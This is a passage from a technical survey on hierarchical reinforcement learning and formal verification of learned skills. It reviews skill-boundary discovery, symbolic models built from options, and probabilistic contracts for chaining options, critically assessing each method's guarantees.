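### Right boundaries, different meanings

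A correct boundary shows when a skill ends but not what the skill does. Each subtask in the grid recordings is defined by a type of object, such as "pick up heart". When Kipf and colleagues examined CompILE's codes, most corresponded to places on the map, with only a weak link to particular objects. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in LOVE. Each skill picked up every type of object about equally often, but several were more likely to pick up objects in a certain direction. One mostly fetched objects above the agent.

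The description-length term may even encourage codes for places. Only six objects are on the map at a time, so if each of the ten object types has its own code, part of the message is used to rule out types that aren't there. Ten equally common type codes have an entropy of $\log 10\approx2.30$ nats. LOVE kept only seven of its ten skills because the other three were hardly ever used, and seven codes have an entropy of at most $\log 7\approx1.95$ nats. The term can't be the whole explanation, since CompILE lacks it and also learned codes for places.

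Whether the difference matters depends on the specification. LOVE's skills could support "The agent is holding something when the skill ends" if their boundaries were exact. But a skill's code alone would not be enough to verify "The agent never picks up the diamond", because the skill that fetches objects above the agent will fetch the diamond whenever it is there. A verifier could still handle this by including the position of every object in the abstract state and working out a separate contract for each layout.

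### Steering a frozen sequence model

The most optimistic recent result comes from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025). An autoregressive model predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. Kobayashi and colleagues trained such models on recordings of agents visiting coloured cells in a set order. In one world, the agent moved around a 7-by-7 grid. In the other, a simulated four-legged ant moved its eight joints to cross a 4-by-4 grid of larger cells. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or subgoals.

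Although the models learned only to predict the next step, their internal activations carried information about the current subgoal. In the grid world, a linear classifier could identify the subgoal about half the time from the middle layers onwards, compared with 30 per cent from earlier layers. The subgoals could also be switched on by applying a hand-selected linear adjustment for each one halfway through the network, and this let the models complete longer tasks in new orders at a high rate.

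The next step was to discover these adjustments without labels. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the sequence model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to steer it. At every step the metacontroller proposes a new code $\tilde z_t$, and a switching gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 decides how much of it to use:

$$z_t=\beta_t\,\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

The code $z_t$ determines the linear adjustment. The gate acts as a termination function: the current skill continues when the gate is near 0, and a new one starts when it is near 1. During training, the part that proposes codes uses the whole recording, because an agent's first few steps often fit several goals. The gate uses only the past, so it can also operate when the agent acts.

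The training loss is the sum of two terms, the error in predicting the recorded actions and a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, on every proposal whose distribution differs from standard random noise. A pure-noise proposal adds no penalty, and a closed gate ignores proposals. The loss is therefore lowest when the gate stays closed and proposals carry information only at the few steps where the skill needs to change. This resembles LOVE's penalty for naming each new skill.

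With the base model frozen, the gate settled close to 0 or 1 without a separate penalty for switching. It opened when the subgoal changed, and Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting segmentation "essentially perfect", but their evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. They show three example recordings from each world, and in a further analysis they judged by eye whether the switches lined up with the subgoals. They report no precision or recall, so it is unclear whether the method beats LOVE's 0.90 and 0.94, or how often it misses.

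### When the base model keeps learning

The same metacontroller usually failed when the base model trained along with it. For most values of $\alpha$, the gate opened once at the beginning and never again, which is the one-segment solution from the ten-step example. The codes are continuous, so there is no limit on their number to rule that solution out. In the grid world, both networks started from random weights, but for the ant, the base model started from its pretrained weights. At least for the ant, pretraining was not enough, and the base model also had to stay fixed.

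Freezing the pretrained model may work because the model already represents one subgoal at a time. A fixed linear adjustment can select "go to blue" but can't easily express a whole route. If the model isn't frozen, it can learn to produce a whole route from a single code.

The frozen version also made later learning possible. Kobayashi and colleagues trained an upper-level policy to choose codes, rewarding it only for completing an entire sequence of subgoals. It reached a high success rate, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the pretrained model, the jointly trained version and an adaptation of CompILE all failed to learn the task within a million episodes. When the gate was forced open at every step, the agent started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve, so the longer skills helped with learning as well as exploration.

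This arrangement suits verification in two ways. The upper level learns while everything below it stays fixed, so a contract for a skill would remain valid however the upper level changed. The gate also uses a hard threshold during this stage, so the upper level learns with the cut-off in place, whereas option-critic needs one added afterwards.

The skills are far from meeting a useful contract. In one test, the researchers collected codes that were active when the ant reached a given colour, then switched to one of them 30 steps into a new run. The ant reached the intended colour in 36 per cent of trials, compared with 23 per cent without the switch. For a transition that never occurred in the recordings, the switch raised the rate from 10 to 24 per cent. These figures probably understate what the best codes can do, because the codes came from random runs and the ant often had to turn back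 from another target, a manoeuvre that is rare in the recordings.

The skills also depend on earlier steps, because the frozen model and the gate both have memory. The same code in the same position can therefore produce different behaviour after different histories. An abstract state that contains only the ant's position would not capture that difference.

### What the good results rely on

These experiments are evidence that learned hierarchies don't always degenerate. LOVE recovered more than 90% of the true boundaries without any boundary labels. It probably succeeded for much the same reason that Wan and Sutton's agent learned doorway options when trained on many tasks with shared parts. The recordings contain the same few subtasks in many combinations, so a method that has to describe them briefly benefits from finding those subtasks.

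But the recordings were unusually tidy because a planner, a trained expert or a hand-written controller made each one by finishing one subtask before starting another. Real recordings include hesitation, abandoned plans and two goals pursued at once, and some of this behaviour has no correct boundary between subtasks to recover. Even in CompILE's grid world, which had a mild form of this problem, an agent whose task was only to visit an object sometimes walked over another object on the way, and the learned termination rule could then stop the skill too soon.

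Kobayashi and colleagues tested the effect of noisy recordings on each of their two networks. The base model still learned useful representations when the recorded agents sometimes acted at random. But the metacontroller found better skills as its recordings became cleaner, so they removed the random variation from the experts' actions before training it. Jiang and colleagues also describe learning from general collections of recordings, which contain noisy or unhelpful behaviour, as an open challenge.

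Fewer of these methods depend on knowing the number of subtasks. This dependence is a serious limitation for CompILE, but LOVE needs only a limit on the number of different skills, and the metacontroller needs neither. The metacontroller does require a frozen base model, but this is the easiest of these conditions to accept in a safety setting, because the lower level would have to stay fixed after verification anyway.

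Learning from recordings also helps with a safety proof. If the recorded agents always walk around the unsafe cell, a skill that copies them well will too, whereas an entropy or distance objective does not reward avoiding it. This protection lasts only while the agent stays near the recorded paths. Copying errors can take it into states that no recording covers, where it has not been trained how to act. Kipf and colleagues did not report how well CompILE reproduced the arm's movements because a fair test would first have required training the policy to recover from small errors.

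## Building a symbolic model from a fixed set of skills

Once the skills are trained and frozen, an engineer still has to choose the abstract states that connect them, and robot designers usually do this by intuition. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) showed that the skills themselves determine what a planner needs: a name for the set of states where each skill can start, and a way to work out the set of states where it can end.

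### Start sets and end sets

In this theory, a symbol is a name for a set of states. "At the table", for example, names all the states in which a robot is close enough to the table. The image of option $o$ from a set $X$ contains every state where the option could end if it started in $X$:

$$\mathrm{Im}(X,o)=\{\,s' : P(s'\mid s,o)>0 \text{ for some } s\in X\,\}.$$

Suppose the agent starts somewhere in $Z$ and plans to run $o_1$ and then $o_2$. It is guaranteed to be able to run both exactly when $Z\subseteq I_1$ and $\mathrm{Im}(Z,o_1)\subseteq I_2$. Longer plans repeat the second test at each step. Konidaris and colleagues prove that start sets and images are enough to check every plan. Start sets and images are also necessary, because any correct test has to express the same conditions.

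The image $\mathrm{Im}(X,o)$ can be hard to describe because it depends on $X$, but options with the subgoal property avoid this difficulty. Let $\mathrm{Effect}(o)$ be the set of all states where $o$ can end, from anywhere in its initiation set. The strong form of the property requires $\mathrm{Im}(X,o)=\mathrm{Effect}(o)$ for every start set $X$. The weak form lets the end state vary with the start, as long as this never changes which options can run next. For example, a robot hand that stops slightly to the left or right of a button can still press it.

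If every option has the property, the model is a graph with one node per option and an arrow from $o_i$ to $o_j$ whenever $\mathrm{Effect}(o_i)\subseteq I_j$. Being at node $i$ means that option $i$ has just ended. A planner needs to know only which option finished last, and this is the exact meaning of "options as states". Each arrow also chains two option contracts with $p=1$ and no forbidden states.

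Many skills change only part of the world. Opening a cupboard, for instance, doesn't move a bottle in another room. The theory therefore also covers options that set some variables and leave the rest alone. Variables that the same options change form a factor, and the finished model is written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. An option's end set needs ten symbols if it has ten factors that vary independently, but it can need up to $2^{10}-1=1,023$, one for every nonempty combination of factors, if they all depend on one another.

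### Two options in FourRooms

In a FourRooms grid where moves never fail, suppose option A goes from anywhere in the northwest room to the west doorway, and option B goes from the west doorway or anywhere in the southwest room to the south doorway. A's only end state is in B's start set, so the plan "A, then B" works from every cell of the northwest room. The model needs only four sets, a start set and an end set for each option.

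If A is changed to "go to the nearest doorway", it ends in the west doorway from some cells and in the north doorway from others. B can't start in the north doorway, so the arrow from A to B disappears, even though the plan still works from part of the room. Konidaris and colleagues handle such cases by splitting the option. One part of A covers the starting cells that lead west, the other covers those that lead north, and each part has the subgoal property. The eigenoption that ends at the nearer end of a corridor splits in the same way.

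The more an option's end state depends on its start state, the more parts the option needs. The northwest room is five cells wide and five cells high, which gives the following counts.

| Option A, started in the northwest room | Parts needed to give each a single end state |
|---|---|
| Go to the west doorway | 1 |
| Go to the nearest doorway | 2 |
| Walk left to the wall | 5 |
| Take one step left | 20 |

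Under the weak property, some of these splits may be unnecessary. For example, if B could start anywhere along the left wall, "walk left to the wall" could remain whole. But splitting one option can also require splitting others. Each part of A has a smaller start set than A did, so an option that used to lead reliably into A may need splitting to determine which part of A can follow.

### What degenerate options produce

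Option-critic's one-step options can start in every cell, so every end set lies inside every start set and the weak property holds. Eight options give a graph with eight nodes and all 64 possible arrows. The graph correctly predicts that any sequence of options can run, but it is useless because each node may mean only that the agent is somewhere in the grid.

The problem appears when a goal is added, because the theory treats the goal as an extra option that can start only in the goal states. A one-step option reaches the goal only from a neighbouring cell, so it has to be split. The part that reaches the goal can start only next to it, which forces another split for cells two steps away, and so on across the grid. The model ends up with about as many symbols as there are cells (104), and the eight options can split into as many as 832 parts.

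A dominant option has the strong subgoal property because it ends at the goal wherever it starts. Its end set needs one symbol, which means only "done". The resulting model is sound for planning. Konidaris and colleagues recommend funnel-shaped skills, which lead from many start states to a few end states that lie inside other skills' start sets. An option that solves the whole task from anywhere is the widest possible funnel, so this advice doesn't rule it out, and neither does the termination critic's entropy objective.

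Exact duplicates add no symbols, because the construction discards repeats.

### The experiments and where their skills came from

The first test was a simulated playroom, in which an agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker among objects such as a light switch and a bell. The researchers supplied 20 options and wrote their start and end sets by hand. A program turned these into 20 symbols that describe a world of 33 continuous variables. A standard planner found the longest test plan, which had 13 steps, in 2.77 milliseconds, while a simple search directly on the sets took 3.15 seconds.

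Learning the sets from examples worked less well. Moving the hand to an object leaves the hand within 0.05 units of it, and pressing the object requires the hand to be within the same distance, so the true ranges match exactly. One learned end set ran from −0.0501 to 0.0500, and one learned start set, for a different object, ran from −0.0497 to 0.0459. With errors of this size, the end set no longer fits inside the start set, and the planner rejects a plan that works. An end set that is too narrow or a start set that is too wide is more dangerous because the planner then accepts a plan that can fail.

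Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced sets with probabilities. A learned classifier estimates the probability that an option can start in each state, and a learned distribution $Z_j$ describes where the agent is after $j$ options. The probability that an $n$-option plan can run to the end is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\int \Pr(s\in I_{o_j})\,Z_{j-1}(s)\,ds.$$

If skill A ends in the west doorway 90 per cent of the time and otherwise somewhere skill B can't start, the plan "A, then B" can be executed with a probability of 0.9.

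They tested this version in the Treasure Game, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and bring treasure back to its starting point. The agent had nine hand-coded options, such as walking left until it reaches a wall, a ladder or a usable object. From 4,000 random option executions, the method split the nine options into 39 and produced 30 symbols and 345 rules. A planner then solved the game in under a fifth of a second. The shortest solution takes 42 option executions, or about 3,800 primitive actions.

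The last test used a real two-armed robot that moved a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The researchers programmed its skills and chose the 167 practice runs by hand. The learned model had 12 rules, and planning took about five milliseconds. The robot opened both containers before picking up the bottle, because it couldn't open either one while carrying it.

In all three tests, people designed the skills, and most of the skills had clear end points. The results show that good skills lead to a compact model, but they don't show that discovered skills do. *Option Discovery for Autonomous Generation of Symbolic Knowledge* (Sartor, Oddi and colleagues, 2022) used the Treasure Game to address this gap. The agent builds each option by repeating one primitive action until a new action becomes available or the current one no longer works. For example, it might walk right until it reaches a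 ladder and can climb.

The agent found 11 options, and the same construction turned them into 1,528 rules. A planner used these rules to produce a 33-step solution. The hand-coded options had needed only 345 rules, but the comparison is rough because both the options and the data differed. The 33-step solution is still the best evidence here that the construction can work with discovered options. But the game's software helped the agent a lot by listing the available actions at every moment, so ladders, walls and usable objects marked the ends of options before any learning.

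### Estimates in place of proved sets

The theorem about plans assumes exact start sets and images, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a model built from learned classifiers. In the Treasure Game, the program treated rules as certain if their estimated chance of running was above 95 per cent, and dropped those below 5 per cent. If each of the 42 options in the solution could start only 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan would run only about 12 per cent of the time. Dropping unlikely rules is reasonable for planning, but it may hide a safety violation that depends on one of them.

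The robot's model has similar weaknesses. In one of 13 attempts to open the cooler, the lid bounced shut, so the model gives this outcome a probability of 7.7 per cent. With so little data, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 36 per cent. Another rule gives a 4 per cent chance that driving to the cupboard flips its light switch. This never happened, and the rule came from an error in compressing the robot's depth images.

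Rare transitions may also be missing from the data. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017) counted how many of the Treasure Game's 240 symbolic transitions an agent observed. Random exploration needed two to three times as many option executions as a method that chose its experiments to improve the model. A verifier can't distinguish a missing transition from an impossible one.

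### Sound symbols and symbols with names

A symbol can be exactly right for planning and still have no obvious meaning. The robot's program labelled its symbols "symbol0", "symbol1" and so on, and the researchers worked out what each one meant by looking at pictures of the states it covered. Sartor and colleagues also named the steps of their agent's plan by hand.

Such names can imply more than the symbols represent. The researchers interpret the robot's symbol3 as "not holding an object", but it describes an arm pose. By design, every skill ends with the arms stowed unless the robot is carrying something. The model's input includes the arm joints, the robot's position and depth images of the two containers, but no measurement from the grippers. If the bottle slipped out while the robot was driving, the arm could stay in its carrying pose and the model would still represent the bottle as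 held. An engineer whose specification mentions holding the bottle would need to check separately that the robot still has it.

The opposite case is harmless. The robot has no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard" because the bottle must be there if it is in neither the cooler nor the gripper. A person can define the missing symbol from the existing ones.

The weak subgoal property causes a more serious mismatch with a specification. An end set may contain both safe and unsafe cells if the same options can start from all of them. The symbol for that set is then sound for planning but can't be used to tell whether the agent is safe. An engineer could separate safe endings from unsafe ones by adding an option that can start only in the unsafe region, just as the theory does with goals. The model would still miss unsafe cells that an option passes through without ending there.

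New skills also require new symbols, even in an unchanged world. In an example from Konidaris and colleagues, a robot in a single room needs symbols for the walls if its skills are driving to the middle of each wall, but symbols for the corners and doors if its skills are following a wall until it reaches a corner or door. Sartor, Oddi and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems*, present an agent that repeatedly discovers options, explores with them and updates its symbolic model.

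### Learning the options and the model together

Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, avoid nameless symbols by choosing the names in advance. Their agent, AgentOWL, receives a list of goal predicates, each of which is true or false in a given state. For three Atari games, the researchers picked some rooms, defined a goal for touching each object in them and ordered the goals by difficulty. For a simulated robot that stacks blocks, a large language model wrote the 15 goals.

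Each option ends when its goal is true or its time runs out, so the intended end points are given in advance. The agent learns a neural policy for each goal and a model of which goals will be true after an option ends. A language model suggests useful intermediate goals and writes short programs that predict when an option will succeed. The agent weights these programs according to its experience.

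The abstract state is the list of predicate values, $f(s)=(g_1(s),\dots,g_m(s))$. Predicting a second option again requires a full state, so the model stores one example state for each list of values. This assumes a version of the subgoal property, that differences between states with the same list don't affect what happens next. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation.

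In Montezuma's Revenge, AgentOWL mastered all 18 goals within a million steps in each of three runs, while the three comparison methods were still at 13 after five million. When the goals came in random order, it mastered an average of 16.7 after five million steps. These are good results for learning, but "mastered" means that an option reached its goal in more than half of its last 100 attempts, and that success rate is far too low for chained contracts.

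A block-stacking test used a threshold of 95 per cent. AgentOWL combined two options, lifting the red block and placing it on the green one, and succeeded in all 100 trials with an arrangement of blocks it had not trained on. An ordinary learning agent succeeded in 73 per cent of trials. Even with AgentOWL's perfect score, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

The lower options also keep changing. When the researchers reset every policy and trained the agent only to reach a key, the options for goals along the route improved too. This helps learning, but any contract for those options would go out of date while the agent was learning a higher-level option.

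AgentOWL uses its model mainly to guide exploration and gradually stops relying on it, so the model can be wrong without ruining the finished policy. The model is least informative when an option fails to reach its goal. It then leaves all the other predicates undefined, because the resulting state is hard to predict. An option that only just counts as mastered could fail on nearly half of all calls, and each failure would count as a possible violation.

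## Hierarchies designed by hand and then verified

A designer can avoid many of the faults of discovered options by deciding where each option starts and stops before training begins, so that the agent learns only the behaviour in between. AgentOWL's options also have end points chosen in advance, but a proof also requires the designer to set a minimum success rate for each option and ensure that each option ends where the next can start.

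### Entry and exit conditions

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) builds a contract into the definition of an option. Each option $c$, called a subsystem in the paper, has a set of entry conditions $I_c$, a set of exit conditions $F_c$, a time limit $T_c$ and a learned policy. It can start only in $I_c$, and it stops only when it reaches $F_c$ or runs out of time. It can therefore recover from a slip, unlike the hand-written doorway options in FourRooms. Its subtask specification is an option contract with a deadline, which requires the option to reach $F_c$ from every state in $I_c$ within $T_c$ steps with probability at least $p_c$.

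The hazard in the experiments is lava, and touching it ends the task at once. Any run that reaches the exit has therefore avoided the lava, so the specification also covers what happens along the way.

For any two options, the exit set of the first must also either lie entirely inside the entry set of the second or not overlap it at all. *A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Persistent Time-Sensitive Tasks* (Li and Belta, 2016) uses a similar rule to join options into longer ones. Every state where the first option might terminate has to be in the second one's initiation set.

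When the sets fit, each state of the abstract model is a group of real states in which the same options can start. Calling option $c$ leads to the next group with probability $p_c$ and to a failure state with probability $1-p_c$. The model is conservative because the failure state also covers harmless outcomes, such as running out of time in an empty corridor. Neary and colleagues prove that if every option meets its specification, the real agent reaches the goal with at least the probability computed from the model.

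### Chaining three contracts

Suppose a plan runs three options in sequence, and each meets its contract with probability at least 0.98 from every allowed start. Let $E_i$ be the event that option $i$ meets its contract. Then

$$\Pr(E_1\cap E_2\cap E_3)=\Pr(E_1)\,\Pr(E_2\mid E_1)\,\Pr(E_3\mid E_1\cap E_2)\ \ge\ 0.98^3\approx 0.941.$$

The second factor is at least 0.98 because a successful first option ends in the second option's start set, and the second option's contract covers every state in that set. The same reasoning bounds the third factor. The argument assumes that the state includes everything that affects what the next option will do, but not that the options fail independently.

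The bound fails if an option can end outside the next one's start set. Suppose a robot can't reverse. Its first option must reach a doorway, and its second can start there only if the robot is facing the next room. In 5 per cent of successful arrivals, the robot faces the wrong way, and the second option always fails from that position. If the options otherwise succeed exactly as often as their contracts require, the whole plan succeeds with probability $0.95\times0.98^3\approx0.894$. If the robot always arrives facing the wrong way, the plan never succeeds, even though each option still meets its contract.

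The first contract doesn't limit how often the robot arrives facing the wrong way, so the only lower bound that follows from the three contracts is zero. Testing each option from its own start set would not reveal the problem. The designer could count only forward-facing arrivals as successes, which may lower the first option's success rate, or train the second option to start facing either direction.

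### Dividing a specification among the options

Neary and colleagues also work backwards, from a requirement on the whole task to a requirement $p_c$ on each option. Their optimiser minimises the sum of $p_c$ over all options, subject to some upper-level policy reaching the goal with the required probability. It never sets $p_c$ below the level the option has already achieved in tests. Once an option has used up its training budget, the optimiser no longer sets $p_c$ above that level either.

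They tested this in a labyrinth with 12 options, most of which cross a single room. The agent's position and direction define 1,600 states, and each action has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a different one. The agent had to reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.95.

At first, the optimiser chose a route straight down through the lava rooms because that route needed only four options. After 600,000 training steps, the required success rates for these four were 0.97, 0.97, 1.00 and 1.00. The option for the upper lava room needed 0.97 but reached only 0.88 within its budget of 500,000 steps. No plan that uses this option can succeed more than 88 per cent of the time.

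The optimiser then switched to a longer route that avoids the lava and uses five other options. Each had to reach 0.99, which is enough because $0.99^5\approx0.951$. Training finished within two million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy that learned the whole task. Neary and colleagues say this comparison is unfair, because they gave their method the entry and exit conditions in advance. In ten runs with different random seeds, every agent met the target by 1.4 million steps.

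The lava room shows that a designed subtask can be unachievable, at least with the training available. The failure was useful because it appeared as a number that the optimiser could plan around. Without another route, the procedure would have reported that the problem had no solution, and the designer would have had to accept a lower target, allow more training or divide the subtask further.

### What 300 test runs can prove

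The theorem requires a success probability that holds from every entry state, but Neary and colleagues estimated each one from 300 runs with randomly chosen starts. The first gap between these quantities is sampling error, which matters more as plans get longer. The table assumes a target success probability of 0.95 for the whole plan. Its last column gives the number of test runs, all successful, needed to establish the required rate for one option with 95 per cent confidence.

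| Options in sequence | Success rate needed from each | Successful runs needed for each, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.983 | 176 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 293 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 585 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 2,921 |

For a five-option plan, 300 runs are just enough if none fails. If three fail, the observed success rate is still 0.99, but the data are compatible with a true rate of about 0.974. At that rate, a plan that uses five options would succeed only about 88 per cent of the time.

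More runs don't close the second gap, because an average over random entry states can hide a bad one, as it can for the termination critic's options. An option that fails from one of its 100 entry states has an average success rate of about 0.99, but the plan always fails if the previous option always ends in that state. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, particularly in a second labyrinth, where the agent rolls a ball and each option has infinitely many entry states. A model checker could compute the exact success rate from every entry state in the 1,600-state grid, where the slip probabilities are available.

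*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* uses certificates instead of sampled rates. It trains a neural policy for each subtask together with a reach-avoid supermartingale, a function that assigns each state a non-negative number. In the basic form, the number is at most 1 where the option starts, falls on average at every step until the agent reaches the target, and is at least 50 in every forbidden state. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or below and falls on average has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever reaching 50, so the option reaches its target safely with probability at least 0.98.

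A certificate of this kind covers all the starting states and the states along the way, as a contract requires. But verifying it means checking the average fall in every relevant state, which needs a mathematical model of how the system moves. The paper tests a prototype in a nine-room environment with random motion.

### Regions that mix different situations

The example of the robot that arrives facing the wrong way is adapted from *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, 2021). In their method, the user marks out subgoal regions, such as the doorways of a maze, and chooses which pairs to connect. The agent learns one option for each connection. Every option starts in one region and stops when it enters any other.

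The regions then serve as abstract states, but the resulting model may not be Markov. A robot that enters a doorway facing the next room can drive straight on, but if it is facing back, the same option takes much longer. The probability of each outcome thus depends on how the robot arrived, which the region's name doesn't record. Adding a region for every heading would not work, because there are infinitely many headings.

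Their conservative algorithm assumes the worst case within each region. Let $T(s,o,Y)$ be the discounted probability that option $o$, started in state $s$, ends in region $Y$, and let $T_{\inf}(X,o,Y)$ be its lowest value over all the states in region $X$. With $R_{\inf}$ defined in the same way for rewards, the algorithm solves

$$V_{\inf}(X)=\max_o\Big[R_{\inf}(X,o)+\sum_Y T_{\inf}(X,o,Y)\,V_{\inf}(Y)\Big].$$

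Suppose the option from the doorway takes 10 steps if the robot faces forwards and 25 if it faces backwards. With $\gamma=0.95$, the discounted probabilities are $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$ and $0.95^{25}\approx0.28$, and the algorithm uses 0.28 for both directions.

Jothimurugan and colleagues compare the resulting policy $\tilde\rho$ with $\rho^*$, the best policy that uses the same options. With $N$ regions, let $\varepsilon_T$ and $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest differences between the best and worst cases for transitions and rewards. If $N\varepsilon_T<1-\gamma$, then

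$$J(\tilde\rho)\ \ge\ J(\rho^*)-\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_R+N\varepsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma-N\varepsilon_T)}.$$

They also prove the same bound relative to the best policy of any kind under three extra conditions: moves never fail, reward comes only from reaching the goal, and every route to the goal passes through the regions in a permitted order.

The bound is too loose to give useful numbers. With ten regions and $\gamma=0.95$, the condition allows differences of less than 0.005, while the robot in the doorway has a difference of 0.32. Even two starts one step apart break the condition unless the option takes at least 45 steps. If $\varepsilon_T$ were 0.001 and rewards did not vary, the bound on the loss would still be 5, in a task where the highest possible return is 1. Jothimurugan and colleagues use the result mainly to advise designers to make each region small, so that its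 states behave alike, and to put the regions at bottlenecks.

$V_{\inf}(X)$ is more useful to a verifier than the comparison with $\rho^*$. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the agent achieves at least this value from every state in $X$, even when the differences are large. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, $V_{\inf}(X)$ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching it. Discounting can make this bound weak, since an agent that is certain to reach the goal after 100 steps has a value of only about 0.006 when $\gamma=0.95$.

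Finding the worst state in a continuous region is usually impractical, so the experiments mostly used another algorithm, which has no guarantee. It trains the options, plans with their average results, records where the agent enters each region, and then retrains them with more starts from those places. It clearly outperformed the comparison methods in mazes of 9 and 16 rooms and in a task where a simulated ant must push a block into a chasm to make a bridge.

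Without the repeated training, performance was poor. The robot often got stuck against walls at the edges of regions, because its options had been trained mainly from the middle. The experiment is a real example of the start-set problem, since the options ended inside the regions the designer had marked, but at points where the next option had hardly been trained.

The choice of regions also affected performance. Small squares in the doorways gave the highest discounted reward, and regions as large as whole rooms did badly. With small squares in the middle of the rooms, the robot still reached the goal almost every time, but by longer routes. Even 20 randomly placed squares, each connected to its seven nearest neighbours, worked in the nine-room maze, although training needed far more samples.

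### Planning over a map of rooms

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) starts from a map of which rooms connect. What happens inside a room can be unknown, as long as a simulator can run it. For each room and exit, the agent learns a policy for leaving by that exit without entering a bad state. A program then constructs a planner that chooses an exit for each room to maximise the chance of reaching a target room. This step is called synthesis because the program constructs the planner from a model and a formal objective.

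The best exit from a room can depend on where the agent entered, because the way to the target may be clear from one door but lead past a bad state from another. The planner's model therefore has one state for each combination of room and entrance. A seven-by-seven grid of rooms with all neighbours connected has 168 such states, compared with 19,600 cells if each room is 20 cells by 20.

The probability of crossing a room comes from a small model that the agent learns along with the policy. Delgrange and colleagues average this probability over the places where the agent is likely to enter, whereas Neary and colleagues' theorem uses the worst entry. An average can predict overall performance if the entry distribution is right. But the agent practises in separate rooms, and the finished planner may send it in at other places or when the moving adversaries are in different positions.

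Delgrange and colleagues prove a bound that allows for this shift by multiplying the error by a constant $\kappa$. To obtain $\kappa$, they take the largest ratio between an entry state's probability in training and in use, and raise it to the power of the number of states. Even a ratio of 1.1 gives $\kappa=1.1^{100}\approx13,800$ when there are 100 states.

The bound for a single room is already very loose. The gap between the real and predicted values is at most $L/(\xi(1-\gamma))$, where $L$ is the average error in the small model's transition probabilities and $\xi$ is the share of steps on which an episode resets. The measured upper estimates of $L$ were between 0.48 and 0.78, and $\gamma$ was 0.99. Even if every episode lasted only one step, the lowest of these estimates would give a bound of 48, although both values lie between 0 and 1. With 50-step episodes, $L$ would have to be about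 0.00001 for the bound to be 0.05.

These estimates probably overstate the model's error. The method calculates error as 1 minus the average probability that the model assigned to what actually happened, so even a perfect model of a fair coin would have an error of 0.5. Rooms with randomly moving adversaries have the same problem. The formula may therefore be a poor measure of the learned model's quality, but a verifier can't replace a loose bound with a guess that the true error is small.

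In the experiment, the agent had to cross a block of rooms without losing all its life points to adversaries or time limits. A standard agent with no hierarchy failed to learn the task, even with extra rewards for approaching the goal. Because the rooms were alike, the hierarchical agent needed only four room policies, one for each direction. Delgrange and colleagues trained these in a nine-room grid and reused them in larger grids.

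| Rooms | Life points | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 0.027 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |

The predicted value is too high in every row, by a factor of about 43 in the second and 760 in the last. Delgrange and colleagues describe the observed values as close to the predicted ones, but only the first row comes near to supporting this. Overestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a safety argument. The model may be predicting that the agent arrives much earlier than it does. With a success rate of 0.70, the predicted value of 0.434 in the second row corresponds to arrival after about 47 steps, and the observed value of 0.010 to arrival after about 420.

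The predictions are all below the plain success rates, but discounting lowers them, so this doesn't make them conservative estimates. These figures come from the 2024 version. A later version, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025), includes case studies where the agent uses visual inputs.

### What the designer has to know

All of these methods depend on regions that someone can define and measure. In the rolling-ball labyrinth, an entry condition requires the ball to be within half a metre of a given point and to move no faster than half a metre per second. The speed limit prevents an option from ending with the ball moving too fast for the next option to control. Both quantities are known exactly in the simulator, but a real robot has to estimate them, and an error near the edge of an entry set could start an option outside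 it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the framework to options whose policies observe only part of the state.

The designer also has to list the hazards. Suppose the safe route through the labyrinth crosses a fire exit that the robot must not block, and nobody has included it in the specification. An option could stop there on every run and still meet its contract. The calculation would still give 0.951, which would be correct for the specification as written. Any method that relies on a labelling function has this weakness, including one that discovers its options.

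Hazards can also appear after verification. Jothimurugan and colleagues placed an obstacle in the middle room of their nine-room maze, so that one of the trained options drove the robot into it. Because the regions were fixed and the options were left unchanged, they needed only a small number of samples to re-estimate the worst-case results and find a detour through other doorways. But someone had to know that the maze had changed, because otherwise the old estimate for the blocked option would have stayed in the model.

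### How large the verified systems are

The table compares the largest tests with the support that each method offers for its success probabilities.

| Method | What people supply | Largest test | Support for the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neary and colleagues | Entry and exit sets, time limits | Grid with 1,600 states; rolling ball with four continuous variables | 300 sampled runs per estimate |
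| Jothimurugan and colleagues, conservative | Regions and connections | Nine rooms with an obstacle, two continuous variables | Worst cases estimated from samples |
| Jothimurugan and colleagues, practical | Regions and connections | Simulated ant with four or five regions | Averages, with no guarantee |
| Delgrange and colleagues | Map of rooms and exits | 49 rooms of 400 cells, with 47 adversaries | Learned model with a very loose bound |

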